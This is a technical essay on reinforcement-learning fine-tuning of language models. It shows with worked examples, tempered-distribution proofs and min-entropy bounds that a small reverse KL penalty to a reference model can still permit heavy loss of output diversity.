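# How little reverse KL from a reference language model it takes to lose most output entropy

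## Background: the KL penalty and the belief that it preserves diversity

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Unconstrained, this training can move the model far from its starting point, so many developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy (the model in training) moves away from the reference model (a frozen copy, usually of the policy at the start). Developers usually measure this movement with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL.

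Many researchers also expect the penalty to protect variety. Variety matters when a user wants ten different story ideas, or when a program samples many attempts at a proof and keeps the one that works. It seems natural that a policy that stays close to a varied reference should stay varied too, but whether it does depends on how "close" is defined.

### Entropy over whole outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response:

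p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1})

An output y is the entire token sequence of one response to a given prompt. The reference model gives it probability p(y), and the policy gives it probability q(y).

Suppose a prompt asks for a primary colour, and the reference model answers "red" with probability 0.5 and "blue" and "yellow" with probability 0.25 each. Red is the mode, the single most probable output. Papers on "mode collapse" often use the word more loosely, for a cluster of similar outputs or one style of solution. The surprise of an output y is −log p(y), which is 0.69 nats for red and 1.39 for blue or yellow. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Entropy, H(p), is the average surprise over the model's own outputs, here 1.04 nats. Its exponential, about 2.8, is the effective number of equally likely answers.

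Now suppose training produces a policy that outputs red with probability 0.8 and the other two colours with probability 0.1 each. Its entropy is 0.64 nats, or about 1.9 effective answers. The cross-entropy, H(q,p), measures how improbable the policy's outputs are under the reference, as the average of −log p(y) over those outputs. It is 0.83 nats, which is below the reference's entropy of 1.04 nats because the policy mostly gives the reference's most likely answer.

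Entropy and KL both add up over the tokens of a response, which can run to hundreds or thousands. A model that averages 0.3 nats of entropy per token has 300 nats over a 1,000-token response. At that length, a KL of 0.01 nats per token is the same as 10 nats per response, so confusing per-token with per-response KL gives an error of a factor of the response length.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence compares two distributions by averaging the log of their ratio, and the result depends on whose outputs the average runs over:

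- Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is the average of log q(y)/p(y) over the policy's outputs. It penalises the policy for producing outputs that the reference finds improbable.
- Forward KL, KL(p‖q), is the average of log p(y)/q(y) over the reference's outputs. It penalises the policy for giving too little probability to outputs that the reference produces.

Reverse KL is also the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so for the policy above it is 0.83 − 0.64 = 0.19 nats. The table adds a second policy, which gives yellow zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the other two answers by the same factor.

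| Policy (red, blue, yellow) | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 (same as the reference) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.29 | infinite |

A policy that never outputs yellow has a reverse KL of 0.29 nats and an infinite forward KL. Reverse KL is averaged over the policy's own outputs, so the missing answer does not enter the average. Researchers who want variety therefore often use forward KL, though not all researchers want the extra entropy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on mathematics problems and found that reverse KL worked better, probably, the paper suggests, because forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful there.

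### The objective and what people wanted from it

The standard training objective is expected reward minus a weighted reverse KL:

J(q) = E_{y∼q}[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖p)

The KL coefficient, β, is the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A gain of ten percentage points in accuracy then offsets 2 nats of divergence at β = 0.05 and 100 nats at β = 0.001.

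The KL penalty comes from optimal control, where Kappen and Todorov developed it in the mid-2000s, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a pretrained sequence model, and the belief that the penalty preserves diversity starts at about this point. Jaques and colleagues trained recurrent networks to write melodies and molecular formulas, and compared two ways of keeping a network close to what it had learned from data. The simpler one adds log p to the reward, where p is the pretrained network's probability for the token. The best policy under that rule is deterministic and always picks the top-scoring token. The KL version also subtracts log q, where q is the policy's own probability for the token. This rewards the policy for being uncertain, so the best policy is no longer deterministic. Jaques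 and colleagues described this entropy term as a welcome by-product of minimising KL, since they considered diversity critical for text, music and molecules.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with a reward model that imitated human judgements. The penalty served as an entropy bonus, kept the policy in the range where the reward model was still valid, and kept the text coherent and on topic in the story-continuation tasks. Without the penalty, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment wrote the same string of gibberish after every sample prompt shown and scored as 99.97% positive. With only an entropy bonus, the outputs differed from one another but were still gibberish. The reference model therefore contributes something that an entropy bonus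 cannot, and the two effects need to be considered separately.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) stated the diversity claim more plainly than earlier work had, saying that the KL term encourages the policy to explore, "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode". It also kept the second purpose, which was to stop outputs from straying too far from what the reward model saw in training. Neither paper tested the entropy claim separately. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists drift away from natural language, over-optimisation of the reward and forgetting of earlier skills as reasons for the penalty, but not loss of diversity.

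### Practice in 2026

KL coefficients have mostly been small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that human ratings peaked at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and that results were poor at both 0 and 2.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most training on human preferences still uses a KL penalty to a reference model. Developers of reasoning models mostly use verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer rather than from a learned model of human preferences, and many have dropped the penalty. Lambert's examples include Magistral, OpenReasonerZero and Skywork OR-1. Developers drop it because verifiable rewards are harder to exploit, the training runs are longer, and they want the policy free to explore. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to 0 throughout to allow exploration,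 because its policy has to learn behaviours that the starting model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early.

Recipes for training agents that use tools have also dropped the KL penalty. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of the course that accompanies the book, GLM-5 removed the penalty, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's own team tested a small KL penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the team left it out of the final recipe. When reasoning researchers do keep a penalty, it can be tiny. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 on grade-school mathematics.

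### What a figure of k nats could mean

If a training report states that the policy stayed within k nats of the reference, what can a reader infer about how varied the policy's outputs still are?

The coefficient β does not determine k, the divergence a run reaches from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target for k and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above target and lowering it when it was below. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, on continuations of about 24 tokens. Divergence can also be measured in a run with no penalty. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which the logged KL to the reference climbs and then fluctuates.

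Nobody can sum over every possible response, so a reported KL is an estimate from samples. The simplest estimator averages log q(y) − log p(y) over responses sampled from the policy. Shah and colleagues showed that an estimator can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient when a training program differentiates it. If a developer adds the simple estimator directly to the loss, its average gradient is zero when the samples come from the current policy, so the reported β has no effect on average. GRPO, the most widely used algorithm for reasoning models, puts a different estimator in the loss, and its gradient is biased too. Shah and colleagues' analysis therefore implies that GRPO only roughly optimises the objective above, which Dymetman treats it as optimising exactly. If so, a theorem about that objective is only a rough guide to what a GRPO run will do.

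Some KL penalties do not use a fixed reference model. The baseline runs in *Target Policy Optimization* start from scratch and penalize KL divergence from a recent snapshot of the policy itself, with β = 0.04. This limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it ends up from any starting model.

### Two opposed beliefs

Some people believe the KL penalty keeps the policy's entropy near the reference model's, while others believe it permits entropy collapse and may even cause it.

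Several papers give formal support to the belief that the KL penalty preserves diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under the objective gives some probability to every output the reference can produce, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is fine, but the conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. A policy that says red with probability 0.998 and each of the other two colours with probability 0.001 also meets this condition, yet its entropy is 0.016 nats, under 2% of the reference's. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) offers a lemma that collapsed reasoning must incur a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the length of the response. Its proof assumes that collapse shifts the policy by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of token positions. The growth follows immediately from that assumption,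 so the real dispute is over whether collapse has to look like that. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) makes the more guarded claim that the penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but with some loss of training accuracy.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL itself, which tends to settle on one peak of the distribution it is fitting. That distribution is the target defined by the reward, so fitting it closely does not mean staying close to the reference. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the target. They argue that with a small β, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimal policy tends to be concentrated, even with forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence*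 (2025) reports a difference between the two divergences. In its experiments, reverse KL gave a single style of solution and forward KL gave several. Its runs with no KL term also lost the ability to solve problems in repeated attempts, which suggests that reverse KL failed to prevent a loss that had some other cause.

Three kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. A proof can establish the most entropy that any policy could lose at a KL of k nats, but not whether training ever finds such a policy. Measurements of existing models supply the quantities that the proofs leave open, chiefly the probability of a real model's mode and the model's entropy per output. Training experiments that repeat one recipe at several values of β come closest to answering the practical question, and their results vary with the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested coefficients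 from 0.001 to 0.3 and found that a strong penalty preserved high diversity on a planning task where the reference was already broad. On a mathematical task, the same coefficient left little diversity and produced far fewer correct answers than a rival method that replayed stored solutions.

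## Splitting reverse KL and the log(1/p) cost of collapse

Reverse KL depends on how varied the policy's outputs are and how probable they are under the reference. If a policy concentrates on outputs that are already probable under the reference, its entropy loss can therefore be far larger than its KL. The exact difference follows from the definitions of KL and entropy.

### Entropy loss and cross-entropy change

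Reverse KL is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, H(q,p) − H(q). Adding and subtracting the reference's entropy, H(p), gives

KL(q‖p) = [H(p) − H(q)] + [H(q,p) − H(p)]

The first bracket is the entropy loss. The second is the cross-entropy change, which is the average surprise of the policy's outputs under the reference minus that of the reference's own outputs. It is negative when the policy moves towards outputs that are more probable under the reference than the reference's typical outputs. The entropy loss then exceeds the KL by the fall in average surprise.

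The reference that answers red, blue and yellow with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 shows both signs:

| Policy (red, blue, yellow) | Entropy loss | Cross-entropy change | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.28 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.04 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.04 | +0.35 | 1.39 |

A policy that favours red loses as much entropy as one that favours blue to the same degree, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more common. The KL is three and a half times larger for blue, because the reference assigns it a lower probability. A policy that always outputs red has no entropy left, but its KL is about the same as that of a policy that outputs blue 80% of the time.

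There is a limit to the effect. KL is never negative, so the average surprise can never fall by more than the entropy does.

In the training objective, the same split turns the penalty into two incentives:

−β · KL(q‖p) = β · H(q) + β · E_{y∼q}[log p(y)]

The entropy term rewards variety. The log p term rewards outputs that are probable under the reference, which discourages variety. Jaques and colleagues found that when they used the log p term without the entropy term, the best policy was deterministic.

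Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the loss of diversity in aligned models to the KL penalty, and propose soft preference learning, which weights the penalty's entropy and log p terms separately. Blaming the penalty alone seems too strong, because if every output earns the same reward, the two terms balance at q = p and the policy keeps all of the reference's entropy. Collapse needs a reward that favours some outputs over others, and the log p term keeps the KL of collapse small when those outputs are already probable.

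### A flat reference, where KL equals entropy loss

Suppose the reference spreads its probability evenly over N outputs. Each output then has the same surprise, log N, so the policy's average surprise is log N whichever outputs it chooses. The cross-entropy change is zero, and

KL(q‖p) = log N − H(q) = H(p) − H(q)

With a uniform reference, a policy at a KL of 3 nats has lost exactly 3 nats of entropy. The lecture notes *Properties of Information Measures 2* give the same identity in terms of entropy, which equals the log of the number of outcomes minus the divergence from the uniform distribution.

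*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two outputs. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the two outputs are equally likely and one is better, the worse one is kept only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With five draws, that probability is 1 in 32, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.14 nats, and the KL is 0.55 nats, the same as the entropy loss. The KL stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, because the entropy loss cannot exceed the reference's entropy.

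*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states the split of the penalty as a lemma, under the heading "Equivalence of KL Penalty and Entropy Bonus". The formula is correct, but the two are equivalent only when the reference is uniform. With any other reference, the average of log p(y) depends on the policy, so a policy can offset a loss of entropy by moving to outputs that are more probable under the reference.

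### The cost of collapsing onto one output

Now let the policy put all its probability on a single output y. Its entropy is zero, and its cross-entropy is the surprise of that one output, so

KL(q‖p) = log 1/p(y)

Collapsing onto an output with a reference probability of one in a thousand takes a reverse KL of 6.9 nats, and one in a million takes 13.8. This depends only on the output's reference probability, not on how many other outputs the reference could produce or how much entropy they contributed.

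Collapsing onto the mode takes less KL than collapsing onto any less likely output, because the mode has the largest p(y). The KL is then the min-entropy, −log max p(y). The min-entropy is the smallest surprise of any output under the reference, and the entropy is the average surprise, so the min-entropy can't exceed the entropy. The two are equal when the reference is flat. The gap between them is the most by which entropy loss can exceed KL, because no policy can have a lower average surprise under the reference than one that always outputs the mode.

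The KL of best-of-n sampling has the same ceiling. Many papers give it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows without limit as n increases, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. As n grows, the policy converges on the output with the highest reward, and the true KL levels off at log 1/p(y) for that output. They also say that a small KL is desirable because it implies that the reference's capabilities are largely preserved. For n = 1,000, roughly the upper end of the range they consider useful, the common formula gives 5.9 nats. But a policy that always produces one output, to which the reference gives probability 0.003, has a KL of 5.8 nats and has lost every capability that needs a different output. A small KL therefore doesn't imply that capabilities are largely preserved without some further fact about the reference or how the policy was obtained.

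A language model can also represent such a policy easily. As Dymetman points out, the model only has to give high probability to one particular token at each position, given the tokens before it. Even a deterministic n-gram model, which chooses each token based on the previous few, can memorise a single path like this.

### Example A: one stock reply

Consider a reference that gives a stock reply, such as a fixed refusal, with probability 0.001. It spreads the remaining 0.999 evenly over e⁵⁰ other replies, about 5 × 10²¹ of them. The stock reply has a surprise of 6.91 nats and each of the others a surprise of 50.00 nats, so the entropy is

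H(p) = 0.001 × 6.91 + 0.999 × 50.00 ≈ 49.96 nats

A policy that always gives the stock reply has lost all 49.96 nats of entropy. Its cross-entropy with the reference has also fallen, from 49.96 to 6.91 nats, so its KL is 49.96 − 43.05 = 6.91 nats. At a β of 0.01, a gain of 0.07 in expected reward is enough to offset the KL penalty. Collapse onto any one of the other replies gives a KL of 50.00 nats.

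This reference's entropy is only 0.04 nats below the 50.00 nats of a uniform distribution over the same replies. Yet because one reply has a probability of one in a thousand, the smallest reverse KL needed to collapse onto a single reply falls from 50 nats to 6.9. Even near-maximum entropy in the reference therefore doesn't mean that collapse requires a large reverse KL.

The entropy lost can also exceed the reverse KL by any amount. If the reference spread the same 0.999 evenly over e⁵⁰⁰ replies, its entropy would be about 499.5 nats, but the reverse KL of collapsing onto the stock reply would still be 6.91 nats.

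### Example B: no stock reply

It might seem that a reference without an unusually common reply is safe. But cheap collapse needs only that most tokens are fairly predictable.

Suppose every response has 100 tokens, which the reference chooses independently. At each position one token has probability 0.9, and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 evenly, with 0.0001 each. The entropy of one token is

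0.9 × log(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log(10,000) ≈ 1.016 nats

and the entropy of the whole response is 100 times that, about 101.6 nats. The most probable response takes the top token at every position. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so collapse onto it costs 10.5 nats. The policy loses 101.6 nats of entropy at roughly a tenth of that KL.

The reference would hardly ever produce this response. *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (MacKay, 2003) uses the same proportions to explain typical outputs. If each of 100 symbols has probability 0.1 of being the rarer kind, the rarer kind appears about 10 times, give or take 3. A typical response in Example B therefore contains about ten unusual tokens. Each has a surprise of 9.2 nats, against 0.1 for a top token, so the unusual tokens account for most of the entropy. A response with exactly ten of them has a surprise of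 101.6 nats, the same as the entropy, so collapsing onto it would take a reverse KL of 101.6 nats.

| Policy always outputs | Entropy loss | Cross-entropy change | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the stock reply | 49.96 | −43.05 | 6.91 |
| A: any other reply | 49.96 | +0.04 | 50.00 |
| B: the most probable response | 101.59 | −91.05 | 10.54 |
| B: a response with ten unusual tokens | 101.59 | 0.00 | 101.59 |

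The policy can lose most of its entropy without becoming deterministic. If it raises the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 at every position and shrinks the others in proportion, it produces the most probable response about 90% of the time. Its entropy is then 1.5 nats, less than 2% of the reference's, and its KL from the reference is 10.0 nats.

Per token, the same change is a KL of 0.10 nats and a fall in entropy from 1.02 to 0.015 nats. Training logs often show per-token figures like these. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tracks average entropy per token and distinguishes it from the entropy of the final answers and of the whole response. It also calls KL(q‖p) the forward KL, so the formula indicates the direction more reliably than the name. The distinction between responses and answers affects how much an entropy loss matters. If a mathematics problem leads the reference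 to two equally likely final answers, the answers account for only 0.69 nats of entropy. A policy could lose 100 nats by settling on one wording for each answer and still give both answers equally often.

The examples differ in how the KL needed for collapse depends on response length. In Example B, this KL and the entropy both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A 1,000-token response would have an entropy of 1,016 nats, and collapse would take 105 nats of KL. That is still a tenth of the entropy, but a large KL in absolute terms. By contrast, collapsing onto a short stock reply takes the same small KL however long the other replies are.

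Tokens in a real model are not independent, and the reverse KL needed for total collapse depends on the model's mode probabilities, which have to be measured. Finding the true mode of a language model is hard, but an upper bound on this KL is easy to get. Taking the most probable token at each step gives one complete response, whose surprise is at least as high as the mode's. If that surprise is 20 nats, total collapse takes at most 20 nats of reverse KL.

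### Partial collapse

A policy may also collapse only some of the time. Suppose that with probability w it outputs y, and otherwise it answers exactly as the reference would:

q = (1 − w) · p + w · (all probability on y)

KL is convex, which means that the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. *Properties of Information Measures 2* proves this from the log-sum inequality. Here one part is the reference itself, with a divergence of zero, and the other costs log 1/p(y). So

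KL(q‖p) ≤ w · log 1/p(y)

The true KL is somewhat lower than the bound, by at most 0.69 nats. The entropy falls roughly in proportion to w. For the stock reply in Example A, the figures are:

| Share moved to the stock reply, w | Bound on KL | Actual KL | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 45.28 |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 2.76 | 25.67 |
| 0.9 | 6.22 | 5.89 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 |

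There is no KL threshold below which the policy is safe from entropy loss. The first tenth of the collapse removes 4.7 nats of entropy at a KL of 0.37, which is more entropy per nat of KL than total collapse removes.

Best-of-n sampling can produce this kind of mixture. Suppose the reward model scores the stock reply highest and all other replies equally. With 1,000 draws, the stock reply appears at least once, and is therefore selected, 63% of the time. The resulting policy has a KL of 3.7 nats and about 19 nats of entropy, having lost about 31. The common formula for best-of-n KL, log n − (n−1)/n, would give 5.9 nats.

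Partially collapsed policies with similar entropy can look different to users. In Example B, a policy that gives the most probable response half the time has about 51.5 nats of entropy left, at a KL of 4.6, and its users see the same response again and again. A policy that always uses the top token for the first 50 positions, and then behaves like the reference, has 50.8 nats left at a KL of 5.3. Its responses open identically but almost never match to the end.

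Forward KL protects against collapse less here than its infinite value for missing outputs suggests. In the mixture, every output other than y keeps a share 1 − w of its reference probability, so forward KL is at most log 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 this bound is 2.3 nats, however improbable y was. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups responses by solution strategy and proves that a finite reward advantage is enough for near-total collapse onto one strategy, even with a forward-KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the best policy puts at least 99% of its probability on the top strategy once that strategy's reward exceeds every other's by 0.1.

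### Averaging over prompts

All of these figures are for a single prompt, but training uses many. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) writes the standard objective with a KL penalty averaged over the prompt distribution. Beirami and colleagues also define KL averaged over prompts. They remark that their theory treats one prompt at a time, but in practice a developer can only solve the problem on average over a set of prompts.

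Averaging KL or entropy over prompts can hide a complete collapse on some of them. If the policy collapses entirely on 10% of prompts, with a KL of 10 nats on each, and matches the reference on the rest, the average KL is 1 nat, the same as if the policy had moved by 1 nat on every prompt. If the reference behaves as in Example B on every prompt, this collapse lowers the average entropy from 101.6 to 91.4 nats, but a mild narrowing on every prompt could produce the same fall.

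A collapse that affects fewer prompts adds less to the average KL. If 1% of prompts concern some sensitive subject, and the policy learns to answer all of them with a stock reply that had a reference probability of 0.001, this adds 0.07 nats to the average. If the developer measures KL on a set of prompts that doesn't include the subject, the collapse adds nothing.

The average KL still limits how widespread total collapse can be. If total collapse on any one prompt takes at least c nats of KL, and the average KL is K, the policy can have collapsed completely on at most a fraction K/c of prompts. With K = 1 nat and c = 10.5 nats, as in Example B, that is just under 10%. To use the bound, a developer has to know the probability of the mode on each prompt. Reporting how KL is distributed across prompts would give more direct evidence.

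The ordinary objective applies the same β to every prompt, but a developer can vary it. Matrenok and colleagues studied training that rewards a policy when at least one of several attempts succeeds. They proved that, when answers are marked only right or wrong, this training has the same best policy as ordinary training with a different β for each prompt. For four attempts, the equivalent coefficient is β divided by 4(1 − s)³, where s is the best policy's success rate on the prompt. It is 250 times β at a 90% success rate and about a third of β at 10%. The penalty is therefore much stronger on prompts the model already solves reliably, where further training would mostly concentrate probability on solutions it already has.

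## What a KL budget guarantees about remaining entropy

The examples so far show that some policies lose most of their entropy at a small reverse KL. A guarantee has to cover every policy whose reverse KL is at most the budget, k, in nats per output. The worst of these policies is the one with the least entropy, and it has a simple form.

### The cheapest policy at a given entropy

Suppose the aim is to bring the policy's entropy down to some level h with as little reverse KL as possible. The standard method is to minimise a weighted sum,

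KL(q‖p) + λ · H(q)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. A larger λ pushes the entropy lower. Since KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, the sum equals H(q,p) − (1 − λ) · H(q). The cross-entropy is linear in q and entropy is concave, so the sum is convex and has a single minimum. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must change nothing, which requires

−log p(y) + (1 − λ) · log q(y) = the same constant for every y

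Solving for q gives

q(y) = p(y)^α / Z, with α = 1/(1 − λ)

where Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all outputs. This is the tempered distribution, written p_α below. At α = 1 it is the reference itself, and as α grows it moves probability towards outputs that were already probable. For the reference that answers red, blue and yellow with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, α = 3 gives cubes in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1. The tempered policy is therefore 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, one of the policies compared earlier.

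A short proof shows that no policy of equal or lower entropy has a smaller KL. For any policy q, the definition of p_α gives

KL(q‖p_α) = α · KL(q‖p) + (α − 1) · H(q) + log Z

The equation also holds when q is p_α itself, and the left side is then zero. Subtracting that case from the general one leaves

KL(q‖p_α) = α · [KL(q‖p) − KL(p_α‖p)] + (α − 1) · [H(q) − H(p_α)]

The left side is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. If q has no more entropy than p_α, the last term is at most zero, which means the first term on the right must be at least zero. So q has at least as large a KL from the reference as p_α does, with equality only if q = p_α.

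*A simple probabilistic construction yielding generalized entropies and divergences* (Bercher, 2012) proves this for policies of equal entropy. The paper comes from statistical physics, where the tempered distribution is called an escort distribution. In the colour example, the policy that drops yellow, with probabilities 0.67, 0.33 and 0, has about the same entropy as the tempered one, 0.64 nats, but its KL is 0.29 nats instead of 0.19.

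### The price of each nat

As α rises from 1, the tempered policies trace a curve of KL against entropy loss. Any other policy has at least as much KL as the tempered policy with the same entropy loss.

The slope of the frontier is the extra KL needed to lose one more nat of entropy. Because p_α minimises KL + λH, a tiny step along the curve leaves that sum unchanged, so KL must rise by λ times the fall in entropy. The slope is therefore

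λ = (α − 1)/α

The KL needed to remove each additional nat of entropy starts at zero, rises with the tempering exponent α and never reaches one nat. Removing the first nats of entropy therefore takes almost no KL, and removing even the last ones takes less than one nat of KL each. The exception is a flat reference, where tempering has no effect and removing each nat of entropy takes exactly one nat of KL.

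How quickly the price rises at first depends on how much the surprise of the reference's outputs varies. Let V be the variance of −log p(y) over those outputs. A small increase in α lowers the entropy by about V times that increase, which follows from Bercher's formula for how the distribution changes along the path. The slope is then about (entropy loss)/V, and adding it up gives

KL ≈ (entropy loss)² / (2V)

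In Example B, where a response is 100 independent tokens, V is about 746. By the formula, losing the first 10 nats of entropy takes 0.067 nats of reverse KL, and the exact figure is 0.068.

The approximation is much less accurate for Example A, which has one stock reply with probability 0.001 and e⁵⁰ equally likely others. V is only 1.9 there because the stock reply is so rare, so the formula predicts that losing 1 nat of entropy takes 0.27 nats of KL, when it actually takes 0.05. As the stock reply becomes more common, the variance grows to more than 460, and losing entropy takes less KL than the starting value suggests. A developer can estimate V from the log-probabilities of a few hundred sampled responses, but that sample would probably miss a reply that appears once in a thousand. The approximation helps explain why small entropy losses take little KL, but it isn't a guarantee.

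### How much the two examples can lose

The table gives the lowest entropy that any policy can have at each KL budget.

| KL budget (nats) | Example A: entropy left, of 49.96 | Example B: entropy left, of 101.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.3 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 13.2 |

In Example A, the ordinary replies are all equally likely, so tempering keeps them equal and only moves probability to the stock reply. The partial collapses described earlier therefore use the least KL possible for the entropy they remove. Removing half the entropy takes about 2.8 nats of KL (at α = 1.16), and 5 nats leaves about a fifth of the original entropy.

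In Example B, tempering reaches a given entropy at the lowest KL, and it is quite different from the partial collapses considered earlier. A policy that repeats the most probable response half the time keeps 51.5 nats of entropy at a KL of 4.6, while tempering reaches about the same entropy at a KL of 2.0. Tempering raises the top token's probability from 0.90 to about 0.954 at every position, so a typical response contains between four and five unusual tokens instead of ten. Users would hardly ever see the same response twice, because 50 nats of entropy still corresponds to about e⁵⁰ equally likely responses. Whether they would mind having fewer unusual tokens depends on what those tokens added to the responses.

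Example B also starts with more entropy and takes more KL to collapse completely, 10.5 nats against 6.9, yet it loses a larger share of its entropy at a budget of 1 nat. The KL needed for total collapse therefore doesn't determine what share of its entropy a reference can lose at a smaller budget.

### Temperature over outputs and over tokens

Tempering resembles lowering a model's sampling temperature to 1/α, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises at every step. But lowering the temperature usually doesn't produce the tempered distribution over whole outputs. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the belief that it does as a common misconception.

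The difference lies in the renormalisation. Let Z_t be the sum by which the program divides at step t. Per-token temperature gives a whole response the probability

p(y)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

whereas whole-output tempering divides by one constant, Z. Each Z_t depends on the tokens that came before it. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two methods agree only if the product of the Z_t is the same for every possible output. Example B meets this condition because its tokens are independent. *A Characterization of Guesswork on Swiftly Tilting Curves* (2018) gives the general result for such sources, that tempering the whole string amounts to tempering each character.

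Real text doesn't meet the condition, and the two methods can even move entropy in opposite directions. Suppose the reference opens with token "a" 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time it opens with "b" and picks evenly among ten endings. Its entropy is 2.05 nats. With α = 2, the results are:

| Distribution | Probability of opening with "a" | Entropy | Reverse KL |
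|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Whole-output tempering | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Per-token temperature of 0.5 | 0.31 | 2.21 | 0.02 |

Lowering the per-token temperature makes "b", the likelier opening token, even more likely but leaves the ten endings that follow it equally likely, so the entropy of the whole output rises. Whole-output tempering instead makes "a" more likely, because the single response that starts with "a" is more probable than any response that starts with "b".

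*Reasoning with Sampling* describes the same contrast in general terms. Whole-output tempering favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations, while low per-token temperature can favour tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Applying whole-output tempering one token at a time would require a measure of how concentrated the continuations after each candidate token are. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states this exactly in terms of the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to probable outcomes. Turning down a model's temperature and recording the entropy and KL therefore can't find the frontier. The model can produce the resulting policies, but others may lose more entropy at the same KL.

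### The min-entropy guarantee

Computing the frontier requires a sum over all possible outputs. A weaker guarantee needs only the probability of the mode. The policy's average surprise under the reference can't be lower than the min-entropy, so

KL(q‖p) = H(q,p) − H(q) ≥ min-entropy − H(q)

and a policy within a budget of k nats must satisfy

H(q) ≥ min-entropy − k

If the most probable response has a surprise of 30 nats and the KL is 10, the policy keeps at least 20 nats of entropy. The guarantee also holds for averages over prompts if the entropy, min-entropy and KL are averaged over the same prompts.

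Once k reaches the min-entropy, no entropy above zero can be guaranteed, because the budget allows the policy to put all its probability on the mode. For smaller k, the guarantee is correct but usually very loose. In Example B, with a budget of 1 nat, it gives a minimum entropy of 9.5 nats, although no policy within that budget can go below 64.5 nats.

Better guarantees need more information about the reference. The Rényi entropy of order α is

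H_α(p) = log(Z) / (1 − α)

where Z is again the sum of p(y)^α. Because KL(q‖p_α) can't be negative, the equation used in the proof above gives

H(q) ≥ H_α(p) − k · α/(α − 1)

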